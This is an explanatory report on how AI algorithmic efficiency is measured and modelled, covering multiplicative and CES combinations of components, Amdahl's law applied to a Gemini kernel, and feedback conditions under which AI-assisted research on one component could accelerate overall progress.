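# Bottlenecks in multiplicative models of AI algorithmic progress

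## Algorithmic efficiency, its components and how its growth is modelled

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI model to a given level of ability. It has risen quickly since the early 2010s, alongside computing power itself. The sources of this rise include better neural network designs, training text and code for the chips. Economists who study AI progress often treat overall efficiency as the product of such components, each of which researchers can improve separately.

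AI systems now do part of this research, and they probably help more with some components than with others. If one component improves fast while another improves at its old pace, the slower one may become a bottleneck that reduces the benefit of improving the rest. How much this matters depends on how the components combine and on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

### Measuring efficiency

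Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text by a factor of about 700. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about a 2.5-fold gain each year, or one doubling every nine months.

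The number depends on what one counts. It likely comes from the researcher Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives this estimate in a note on a public training contest (METR note, 2026). Training on fixed hardware takes less time when it needs fewer arithmetic operations or when the chips get through the same operations faster. For operations alone, the note reports a gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 times over the seven years. The rest of the 707, a factor of roughly 17 to 26, would then come from faster use of the chips. Progress can also be measured in dollars. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the cost of matching GPT-2 at about $73 in January 2026, against some $43,000 in 2019. That 600-fold fall includes cheaper hardware, so it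 is not a measure of A.

Hernandez and Brown made a similar calculation for image recognition in 2020, finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that better vision algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. It also showed that choosing an easy or a hard target score could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten. For language models, Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in February 2026 that efficiency was rising about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The GPT-2 figure is narrower because it covers one old target in text prediction and excludes the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

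### The components, and why analysts multiply them

*Architecture* is the layout of the neural network: how its layers connect and what each one computes. *Training data* covers the text the model learns from and how developers filter and mix it. The *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts the network's internal numbers after each batch of text. *Low-level code* controls how the chips do arithmetic and move data. *Inference compute* is the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. It falls outside A, which covers only training, and Cunningham and colleagues give it a separate efficiency term in an extension of their model. It still matters here because AI systems that do research need compute to run, so reducing the compute each one uses lets more of them run.

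Each of these headings covers many separate inventions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 of them in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Analysts multiply components because most improvements save a proportion of the compute rather than a fixed amount. If a better optimiser halves the compute a training run needs, and better data halves it again, the run needs a quarter as much and A has risen fourfold. With two components, the simplest version is A = A1 × A2, and the percentage growth in A is roughly the sum of the percentage growth in each component. Gundlach uses this approach in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Training the largest GPT-2 cost up to about $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in a 2024 replication. He attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer operations,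 which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for better low-level code and fuller use of the chips. This remainder is uncertain, because he warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four. It is also far smaller than the factor that Whitfill's figures leave for faster use of the chips, though Whitfill's calculation holds the hardware fixed and Gundlach's divides out its price.

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR studied, shows the same arithmetic in a cleaner setting. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed score on eight chips. From May 2024 to March 2026 they set 77 records by changing the architecture, optimiser, low-level code and division of work between chips, and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR attributed a factor of 6.7 to ideas that entrants imported ready-made, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented.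 These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the overall 31-fold speedup up to rounding.

That match is true by construction, since each record's gain is a ratio to the record before it. The claim that gains found separately will multiply when developers combine them is much stronger, and the evidence supports it less well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations one at a time from a small modern network and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The product of the single gains, including the switch from an older type of network, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. The actual combination gave 7.9-fold, or about three doublings instead of nearly four and a half. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the size of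 the shortfall may differ for large ones. Still, the plain product looks more like a convenient first approximation than a finding about how components combine.

### Effective compute and the three uses of compute

Algorithmic progress can be described equivalently as needing less compute for the same capability or getting more capability from the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate both in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The two descriptions are linked by effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. If a laboratory triples A and quadruples T, its effective compute rises twelvefold, and its new model should be as capable as one trained with the old methods on twelve times the old compute. In the simplest models of progress, capability, C, depends on A and T only through this product. This assumes that an improvement reduces the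 compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs, which some evidence contradicts.

Training compute is only one of the uses to which an AI company puts its chips:

- *Training compute* (T) goes into the models the company releases.
- *Experimental compute* (E) goes into testing research ideas, usually on models that nobody outside will see.
- *Inference compute* (K) runs finished models, including any that write code or plan experiments for the company's own researchers.

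Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%. The distinction matters for models of algorithmic progress because training compute raises capability directly, while experimental compute and the inference compute used to run AI researchers raise A through research.

### Elasticities, levels and growth rates

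An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and, as a result, finds 0.5% more improvements a year, the elasticity of improvements to researchers is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 over a wider range, doubling the researchers multiplies the yearly improvements by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. A power function Y = X^a has elasticity a everywhere. In general, the elasticity is the local slope on logarithmic axes, ∂log Y/∂log X, and it can change as the input grows.

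Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability adds 0.3% to a company's research effort, then 1% more efficiency adds about 0.6% to research effort.

A report that AI has "doubled" progress can mean a gain in the *level* of efficiency or a gain in its *growth rate*. If A doubles every year, it follows the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A single discovery in the first year that makes A permanently twice as high changes this to 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, and the field stays exactly one year ahead of its old schedule. If A instead starts to double every six months, the sequence is 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the lead over the old path keeps widening. The two changes are easy to confuse because they look the same after one year.

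### The Jones equation

Most of these models share an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion. Applied to AI it reads:

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which A is rising. R is research input, which may combine people, experimental compute and AI researchers. The exponent λ is the elasticity of new progress to research input. At λ = 1, doubling research input doubles the progress per month. At lower values it less than doubles progress, for instance because several teams chase the same idea. The exponent 1−β is the elasticity of new progress to the efficiency already achieved. It reflects the net effect of past discoveries, which give researchers better tools but also use up the easy ideas.

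Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = R^λ × A^(−β), which makes β easier to interpret. For a given research effort, doubling A halves the growth rate if β = 1, lowers it by 29% if β = 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if β = 0.

A second METR study of the speedrun can be used to estimate β. METR (2026) estimated, from interviews with two leading entrants and an AI model's judgement of the code, that each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of human work. This effort stayed roughly flat while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. A had doubled with no change in the effort per percentage gain, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. This result is unreliable because the estimates of hours are rough and leave out much upstream research, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. In the work that Cunningham and colleagues review, the elasticity 1−β is well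 below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so β is well above 0.

### Three regimes with fixed inputs

If human labour and compute stop growing, how algorithmic efficiency (A) then grows depends on the total elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A. This is the percentage rise in the rate of progress (Ȧ) that follows a 1% rise in A, counting every channel through which A affects Ȧ.

If the total elasticity is below 1, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls. At 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. At exactly 1, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential, but any deviation from 1 makes growth slow down or speed up. Above 1, growth speeds up without outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. At 1.5, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, infinitely many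 doublings take about 41 months in total, so A theoretically reaches infinity by then. Real elasticities need not stay constant, and an acceleration can end well before that point.

When humans do all the research, the total elasticity is 1−β. AI adds a second channel, because higher A makes models more capable and more capable models add to R. If e is the elasticity of research input with respect to A through this channel, the total elasticity becomes (1−β) + λe. For positive β, this exceeds 1 when λe > β, or equivalently when (λ/β) × e > 1.

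The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If AI did all the research and effective research effort rose in proportion to A, then e would equal 1 and progress would accelerate only if r were above 1. Much of the debate about runaway progress in AI software is therefore about whether r is above 1. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

### Balanced growth

In practice, research inputs have not stood still. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. When R rises at a steady rate, a β above zero no longer means that growth in A must fade. More research pushes the growth rate up while the growing scarcity of easy ideas pulls it down, and the two settle into balance when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. From then on both grow at constant rates, the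 path that economists call balanced growth, and

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R.

With r = 0.5 and a research effort that doubles every year, A doubles every two years. If A grows faster than this, the difficulty of further gains rises faster than research effort, and A's growth slows back to this rate. Epoch AI describes r in terms of cumulative research, where each doubling multiplies efficiency by 2^r. On a balanced growth path, cumulative and yearly research grow at the same rate, so the two definitions agree.

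If AI permanently doubles research input in a single step, with no further feedback, the growth rate of A jumps by a factor of 2^λ and then gradually returns to its earlier value. A ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. To raise the growth rate permanently, AI has to keep research input growing faster than before or strengthen the feedback from A to further progress.

Balanced growth also makes the historical record harder to interpret. Any positive β produces a steady doubling of A while research inputs grow exponentially, so a doubling every nine months does not establish the knife-edge case of exponential growth. To find out what would happen with fixed inputs, analysts have to compare the growth of A with the growth of research effort, which is hard to measure.

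## How a gain in one component changes overall efficiency

How much an improvement in one component raises overall algorithmic efficiency depends on how that component combines with the others. *Pass-through* measures this effect as the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to that component.

In the product A = A1 × A2, the pass-through of each component is always 1, so a 10% gain in either component raises A by 10% if the other stays fixed. Under some other ways of combining components, a component's pass-through falls as it improves relative to the other, and the slower-improving component becomes a bottleneck.

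### Four ways to combine two components

A weighted product gives each component an exponent:

A = A1^(1−w) × A2^w

Taking logarithms gives log A = (1−w) log A1 + w log A2, so the pass-through of A2 is w at every level of A2. With w = 0.1, each doubling of A2 raises A by 7%. Strictly speaking, this form has no bottleneck, because enough progress in a component with a low weight could still raise A to any level, although each doubling contributes little. The weights here sum to 1, so A doubles when both components double. In the plain product, each component has a weight of 1 because it is measured by the factor of compute it saves on the whole training run.

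Costs add when training involves two necessary processes and each uses compute of its own. If process 1 needs 1/A1 units of compute and process 2 needs 1/A2, then

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2, or equivalently A = A1 × A2 / (A1 + A2).

In logarithms, log A = log A1 + log A2 − log(A1 + A2). A 1% rise in A2 adds 1% to A through the second term and subtracts A2/(A1 + A2) of 1% through the third. The pass-through is therefore 1 − A2/(A1 + A2) = A1/(A1 + A2), which is also process 2's share of total compute. As process 2 becomes more efficient, this share shrinks, so further improvements to it reduce total compute by less. Once A2 is much larger than A1, each further doubling of A2 roughly halves its pass-through, which tends to zero. Cunningham and colleagues use this form of A as their example of a bottleneck.

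The bottleneck is most severe when overall efficiency is the minimum of the two components, A = min(A1, A2). The lagging component then has a pass-through of 1 and the leading one has a pass-through of 0. Similarly, a production line with two machines runs at the pace of the slower one, so speeding up the faster one does not raise output. The additive form, which sums the compute each process needs, is more like a single worker who does both jobs in turn and can spend time saved on one job on the other. The minimum therefore suits cases where compute cannot move between the two processes, and the additive form suits cases where it can.

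Economists often combine labour and capital with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which contains all three forms:

A = [(1−w) × A1^ρ + w × A2^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one component can make up for another. If A2 rises by 1% relative to A1, an extra unit of A2 becomes about 1/σ percent less valuable relative to an extra unit of A1. Components with σ below 1 are complements, and components with σ above 1 are substitutes. Differentiating log A with respect to log A2 gives the pass-through of A2:

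w × A2^ρ / [(1−w) × A1^ρ + w × A2^ρ]

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A2^ρ shrinks as A2 grows, and the pass-through tends to 0. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0, both powers approach 1, and the pass-through becomes w, as in the weighted product. As σ approaches 0, ρ goes to minus infinity, and the function becomes the minimum of the two components.

Added costs correspond to σ = 1/2. Then ρ = (1/2 − 1)/(1/2) = −1, and the CES function becomes 1/A = (1−w)/A1 + w/A2. With equal weights, this is the added-cost formula apart from a constant factor of 2, which cancels in the ratio of A after a change to A before it.

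### A numerical comparison

Suppose A1 and A2 both start at 1 with equal weights, and only A2 improves. The table gives the factor by which overall A increases.

| How the components combine | A2 doubles | A2 rises 10-fold | A2 rises 100-fold | Ceiling on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added costs (σ = 1/2) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| CES with σ = 3/4 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
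| Equal-weight product (σ = 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| CES with σ = 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |

When the compute requirements of the two processes add, they initially total 1 + 1 = 2 units. A tenfold gain in A2 cuts this to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 units, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 2/1.1, or about 1.82. By then the pass-through of A2 has fallen from 1/2 to 1/11. After a hundredfold gain it is 1/101, and almost all the remaining compute goes to process 1.

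Doubling A2 multiplies overall efficiency by 1.33 to 1.46 under all four forms other than the minimum, so an analyst with noisy data on modest improvements would struggle to tell these four apart. After a hundredfold gain in A2, their highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 15. Past data in which the components advanced more or less together are therefore a weak guide to what happens when AI improves one of them far more than the others.

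For any σ below 1, improving A2 alone can raise efficiency only up to a limit, but that limit may be very high. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 1/2, 8 at σ = 3/4 and 512 at σ = 0.9. The fact that two components are complements therefore doesn't show that a bottleneck is near.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know the added-cost case as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that computers could advance only by linking many processors. About 40% of the instructions in real workloads were "housekeeping", such as managing data, which the machine had to do in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose system might reduce this overhead by a factor of two, but very probably not by three. However fast the rest became, the remaining overhead would limit total throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. Halving the overhead to 20%, for instance,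 gives a ceiling of 1/0.2 = 5. Amdahl acknowledged that engineers had overcome earlier obstacles one after another, but argued that the bottlenecks left in sequential computing remained because they were hard to remove.

The 1967 paper contains no equations. In its modern form, the law concerns a task in which one part takes a fraction f of the total time. If that part becomes k times as fast and nothing else changes, then

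overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k].

This formula is the σ = 1/2 function with w = f, A1 = 1 and A2 = k. As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted chip design, assuming for illustration that writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. An AI system that writes designs 20 times as fast would speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one would speed it up by a factor of 1.25. If AI also speeds up specification, debugging or checking, f is larger because it covers more of the work.

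### Testing the law on a Gemini kernel

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that speeding up an important kernel in its Gemini language models by 23% cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The AlphaEvolve system found the speedup by using Gemini models to propose changes to the program, running and scoring the results automatically, and building on the most promising versions.

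The white paper on the system, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, gives the same two figures and explains the change. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the surrounding operations. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size, without changing the underlying mathematics. It tuned the rule on half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use, and the developers kept the other half to test whether the rule worked more generally. The 23% is an average gain over a rule that human experts designed.

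These figures are enough to estimate how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If this saving reduced total training time by 1%, then

f × 0.187 = 0.01, so f = 0.053.

The kernel took about 5.3% of training time. Even if it had become infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only 5.3%, and the number of training runs that the same chips could complete would have risen by just under 6%, since 1/(1 − 0.053) ≈ 1.056. The actual 23% speed-up raised this number by 1% and reduced the kernel's share of training time to about 4.4%, so another speed-up of the same size would help slightly less.

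The estimate is rough. If the published 1% was rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could be between 2.7% and 8%. If the 23% is a reduction in running time, not a gain in speed, the share is 4.3%. The calculation also assumes that the average over matrix shapes reflects how often training uses each shape, and that the chip did no other useful work while the kernel ran. None of these uncertainties changes the main result that pass-through from this kernel was around one-twentieth.

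A component can also have little room for improvement. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can only double in speed. If the Gemini kernel ran at 50% efficiency before the change, speeding it up could cut training time by at most 2.7%, half of what Amdahl's law alone allows.

The small overall gain does not imply that AI can make only small improvements to low-level code. Another AlphaEvolve result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. That is close to the benefit of the 23% kernel speed-up, because the rule affects the whole fleet. A year later, Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments firm Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. By Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible only if the changed parts had taken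 up at least half of the training time. The Klarna project must therefore have changed much more of the training process than one small kernel, though Google DeepMind does not break down the gain.

### When the shares can change

Amdahl's formula holds the size of the task fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a faster computer usually run larger problems on it. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs spent 0.4% to 0.8% of their time on work that had to run in sequence. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula would limit their speed-up to between about 110 and 200. The Sandia team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because it had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. The parallel work grew almost in proportion to the number of processors, while the sequential work barely grew.

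Gustafson measured how much more work a machine could do in a given time. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed for a given capability, so a larger problem does not automatically mean a higher A. The objection still applies in a weaker form, because developers can reach the same capability with different designs. If one operation comes to need much less compute, they can build networks that rely more on it and less on operations that need a lot of compute.

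The CES function can represent this. Let η be the elasticity of substitution between the two processes themselves, which measures how readily developers can use more of one and less of the other. If developers divide compute optimally between the processes, the elasticity between their efficiencies is σ = 1/(2 − η), for η between 0 and 1. When developers must use the processes in fixed proportions, η is 0 and σ is 1/2, which is the case in which their compute requirements add. When η is 1/2, σ rises to 2/3, and when η is 1, σ is 1 and the bottleneck disappears. Amdahl's law is therefore the pessimistic end of this range. It is a good guide to the effect of a single change in a finished design, such as the Gemini kernel, but is less reliable over several years, because developers can redesign the system to make more use of processes that have come to need less compute.

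### Which gains multiply and which add

Multiplicative and additive models can both apply to the same training run. Training time is the number of operations multiplied by the average time per operation. An optimiser that reaches the same result in half as many steps runs every kernel half as often, so its gain multiplies with any gain in the kernels. A faster matrix-multiplication kernel reduces only the time spent on matrix multiplication, which adds to the time that other kernels take. The right form depends on whether an improvement reduces the time spent in every kernel or in only one.

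Experiments on architecture are harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues found a shortfall like the one from their combined innovations in a narrower test, where they took a modern network and reversed four design changes introduced since 2017. Multiplying the separate estimates for these changes predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but reversing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The size of the gap depends on the method, because comparing individual training runs, instead of trends fitted across model sizes, gave a combined loss of 2.7-fold.

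A gap in the same direction would also appear if total compute were the sum of what each process uses. Suppose two processes each used 1 unit of compute and now use 0.1, so A has risen tenfold. Putting the old version of either process back into the finished system would raise its compute from 0.2 units to 1.1, a factor of 5.5. Multiplying the 5.5-fold estimates for the two processes would suggest a total gain of about 30, when the true gain was 10. But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because parts designed to work together perform badly when one is replaced with an older version, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Since the gap could have this other cause, it does not show that σ is below 1.

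### Long-run growth when components grow at different rates

Suppose now that each component grows at its own steady rate, with no feedback from A to research. The growth rate of A is then an average of the component growth rates, weighted by pass-through:

growth of A = (1 − p) × growth of A1 + p × growth of A2,

where p is the pass-through of A2. The CES formula implies that the ratio p/(1 − p) is proportional to (A2/A1)^ρ. If A2 grows faster than A1, the ratio A2/A1 rises without limit, and the sign of ρ determines what happens to p.

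- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and p tends to 0. A ends up growing at the rate of the *slowest* component.
- If σ is exactly 1, p stays at w. A grows at the *weighted average* of the two rates for ever.
- If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and p tends to 1. A ends up growing at the rate of the *fastest* component.

The same logic underlies "weak link" models of whole economies, such as Jones and Tonetti's. In these models, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite.

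For example, let A1 double every two years and A2 every six months, starting from equal levels and with equal weights. If A is their weighted product, it doubles 1.25 times a year indefinitely. If their costs add, growth starts at the same rate but slows to 0.67 doublings a year after two years and 0.52 after four, close to A1's rate of 0.5. With σ = 2, growth rises from 1.25 doublings a year to 1.83 after four years, approaching A2's rate of 2. If A is the minimum of the two, it grows at 0.5 doublings a year from the start.

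When σ is close to 1, the growth rate takes a long time to reach the limit given by the rule, which is the slowest rate for σ just below 1 and the fastest for σ just above it. With σ = 0.9, A in this example still doubles 1.08 times a year after four years. It takes 18 years to slow to 0.67 doublings a year, a rate it reaches in two years under added costs. For a forecast of only a few years, the difference between σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9 can therefore matter more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.

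## When faster progress in one component sustains itself

So far, each component has improved independently of the other. Now suppose AI models help researchers improve A2 but not A1. Progress in A2 then depends on how capable the models are, which depends partly on A2. Cunningham and colleagues use this set-up to work out when AI's help with one part of training can make overall efficiency grow ever faster. They think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

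### The feedback condition

Suppose that human research effort, compute and A1 all stay constant. A 1% improvement in A2 then works its way round a loop:

1. Overall efficiency, A, rises by p%, where p is the pass-through of A2.
2. Models become more capable. If κ is the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency, capabilities (C) rise by κ × p%.
3. More capable models speed up research on A2. If θ is the elasticity of progress in A2 to capabilities, A2's monthly improvement, Ȧ2, rises by θ × κ × p%.

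For example, if p = 0.5, κ = 1 and θ = 1.2, a 1% improvement in A2 speeds up further progress on A2 by 0.6%.

The level of A2 also affects further progress directly, through the exponent 1 − β in the Jones equation. The total elasticity of Ȧ2 with respect to A2 is therefore (1 − β) + θκp. If this elasticity exceeds 1, the growth rate of A2 rises as A2 improves.

Overall efficiency can behave differently. With A1 fixed, A grows at p times the growth rate of A2, and p may change along the way. Let s be the percentage change in p that follows a 1% rise in A2. The same 1% rise changes the growth rate of A2, which is Ȧ2/A2, by (1 − β) + θκp − 1 percent. The 1 comes off because A2 is in the denominator. Since the growth rate of A is the product of p and the growth rate of A2, the two percentage changes add, and A's growth accelerates if

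(1 − β) + θκp + s > 1.

The three terms on the left have different causes:

- *1 − β* is the direct effect of past improvements to A2. At β = 1 it is zero, so a constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to A2 each month, which is a shrinking percentage.
- *θκp* is the strength of the loop through AI. It is small if any one of the three links is weak enough.
- *s* is the effect of changing pass-through. It is zero for a weighted product, negative when the components are complements and positive when they are substitutes. For the CES function, s = ρ(1 − p).

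An elasticity of an elasticity, such as s, is called a superelasticity. Cunningham and colleagues use that name for a similar term later in the loop, where efficiency turns into capabilities.

The condition does not depend on the scale used to measure capabilities. On a scale where the same advance is twice the percentage gain, κ doubles and θ halves, so their product is unchanged. The examples below therefore set C = A, which makes κ = 1. They also set β = 1.

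### Constant pass-through

In a product with equal weights, p is always 1/2 and s is zero. The left side of the condition is then θ/2, so growth accelerates only if θ is above 2. The threshold would be 1 if A2 made up all of algorithmic efficiency, and 10 if A2 had a weight of 10%.

At θ = 1.2 the total is 0.6, so growth slows, and each doubling of A2 takes 1.32 times as long as the one before. At θ = 2.4 the total is 1.2, so growth speeds up, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, A2 reaches infinity after 7.7 years in these equations. Growth accelerates much more gently than the word "explosion" suggests, at least in the early years, because the total is only slightly above 1.

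A loop that fails the condition can still raise long-run growth if A1 keeps improving for other reasons. Suppose A1 grows at a steady rate g and θ = 1.2. The growth rate of A2 is proportional to A^1.2/A2, so it is constant only when A2 grows 1.2 times as fast as A. The growth rate of A is the average of the two component rates:

growth of A = ½ × g + ½ × 1.2 × growth of A.

Solving this gives long-run growth rates of 1.25g for overall efficiency, A, and 1.5g for A2. Without AI's help, and with constant human effort, A2's growth rate would fall to zero and A would end up growing at 0.5g. AI therefore makes A's long-run growth rate 2.5 times as high in this example, even though the loop cannot sustain an acceleration by itself. If A1 doubles every year, the gap between A's growth rate and its final value eventually halves about every 20 months.

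For any θ below 2, the long-run rate is g/(2 − θ), which is 2.5g at θ = 1.6 and 10g at θ = 1.9. Near the threshold of θ = 2, a small error in θ changes the forecast a lot, and nobody can yet measure θ to within 0.1.

### Falling pass-through and growth spurts

The result changes if the compute requirements of the two processes add together. In this example, A1 is fixed at 9, A2 starts at 1, and θ = 2.4. Process 2 initially uses 90% of the compute, so p is 0.9. As A2 improves, p falls. Since s equals −(1 − p), the left side of the condition becomes 2.4p − (1 − p), or 3.4p − 1. The table shows the system as A2 rises, with both growth rates relative to their starting values.

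| A2 | Overall A | Pass-through of A2 | Left side of the condition | Growth rate of A2 | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.06 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 6.3 | 3.71 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 12.6 | 5.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 7.63 | 0.15 | −0.48 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 8.26 | 0.08 | −0.72 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Overall growth accelerates until A2 reaches 6.3, then slows. A2's own growth keeps accelerating until A2 reaches 12.6, where θp falls to 1. Between these two points, a team working on A2 would see its own progress speed up while overall progress slowed. A can never pass 9, because process 1 still needs its 1/9 of a unit of compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In their analysis, the spurt stalls unless AI also starts to speed up work on the bottleneck. Models with several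 feedback loops cover that possibility.

The spurt happens here because AI starts by improving the process that uses most of the compute. If A1 and A2 had started equal, p would have been 0.5 and the left side only 0.7, so overall growth would have slowed from the start. For a process with a small share of compute, θ must be very large. The Gemini kernel that Google DeepMind sped up by 23% had a pass-through of about 0.053. Under the same assumptions, θ would have to exceed 37 for AI's work on that kernel alone to accelerate overall efficiency.

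When two processes run in parallel, the gains from speeding up one can end abruptly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that turns documents into training text for a language model. CPUs render the next documents as images while GPUs transcribe the pages that are ready. Transcription is the slower step, so speeding it up would raise output, but only until rendering became slower.

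If A1 grows at a steady rate g in the added-cost example, A has no fixed ceiling, but it still cannot exceed A1. A2 eventually grows faster than A1, at 2.4g, so A ends up growing at A1's rate, g. This long-run rate is the same for any θ above 1, whereas in the product case raising θ from 1.2 to 1.6 doubled it.

Here AI raises the level of overall efficiency, A, but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose that, without AI, growing human effort would have kept A2 at one-ninth of A1. A would then have stayed at one-tenth of A1. With AI's help, A approaches A1, so it ends up almost ten times as high as it would have been.

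The length of a spurt depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. With added costs (σ = 1/2), overall growth peaks after A has risen 4.1-fold. If σ is 3/4 instead, with A1 still fixed, θ still at 2.4 and the initial pass-through still at 0.9, growth peaks after A2 has improved about 840-fold and A about 134-fold. At σ = 0.9, A2 would have to improve three-billion-fold before the peak. Hardly any real component has that much room for improvement, so something else would probably end the spurt first.

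### Ceilings on a component

Self-sustaining progress could end if the component itself reaches a limit. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, however much AI helps. In the added-cost example, if A2 could only double from 1 to 2, A would rise by 82%. Pass-through could still be high afterwards, but A2 would have no further gains to pass on.

A ceiling can slow progress well before the component reaches it. A common way to model this is the logistic curve, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses for AI capabilities as a whole. For one component with a ceiling M, the logistic model multiplies Ȧ2 by 1 − A2/M, the fraction of the ceiling that remains. This subtracts A2/(M − A2) from the left side of the feedback condition. The amount subtracted is 1 when A2 is at half its ceiling, 3 at three-quarters and 9 at nine-tenths.

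In the product example with θ = 2.4, the left side was 1.2 without a ceiling. With this ceiling, acceleration ends when A2 reaches one-sixth of M. Code that uses half the chip's capacity is well past that point, and θ would have to exceed 4 for growth to accelerate from there. The exact figures depend on the logistic form. If researchers could keep finding improvements at full speed until none were left, growth would accelerate up to the ceiling and then stop.

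Some code is already close to its limit. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) rewrote the code for attention to run on recent NVIDIA chips. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. In one test, the chip's matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles. Eliminating the remaining idle time would have made the code only about 3.7% faster.

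A chip can't be more than 100% busy, but that limit applies to a fixed amount of matrix arithmetic, and developers can sometimes reduce the amount. Stashuk and colleagues did this for a version of attention where each token (a word or fragment of a word) draws only on itself and earlier tokens. They skipped blocks of the calculation whose contribution had to be zero. By their formula, this removes a tenth of the matrix operations for passages of 1,024 tokens and about 3% for passages of 4,096.

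New chips can also restore room for improvement. The February 2026 online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers must keep tuning their code just to use the same percentage of ever-faster chips' capacity. If they succeed, an outside observer sees more compute but no gain in efficiency, so also counting the tuning as algorithmic progress would count part of the gain twice. The feedback condition also assumes that hardware stays fixed, so new chips can't provide this room.

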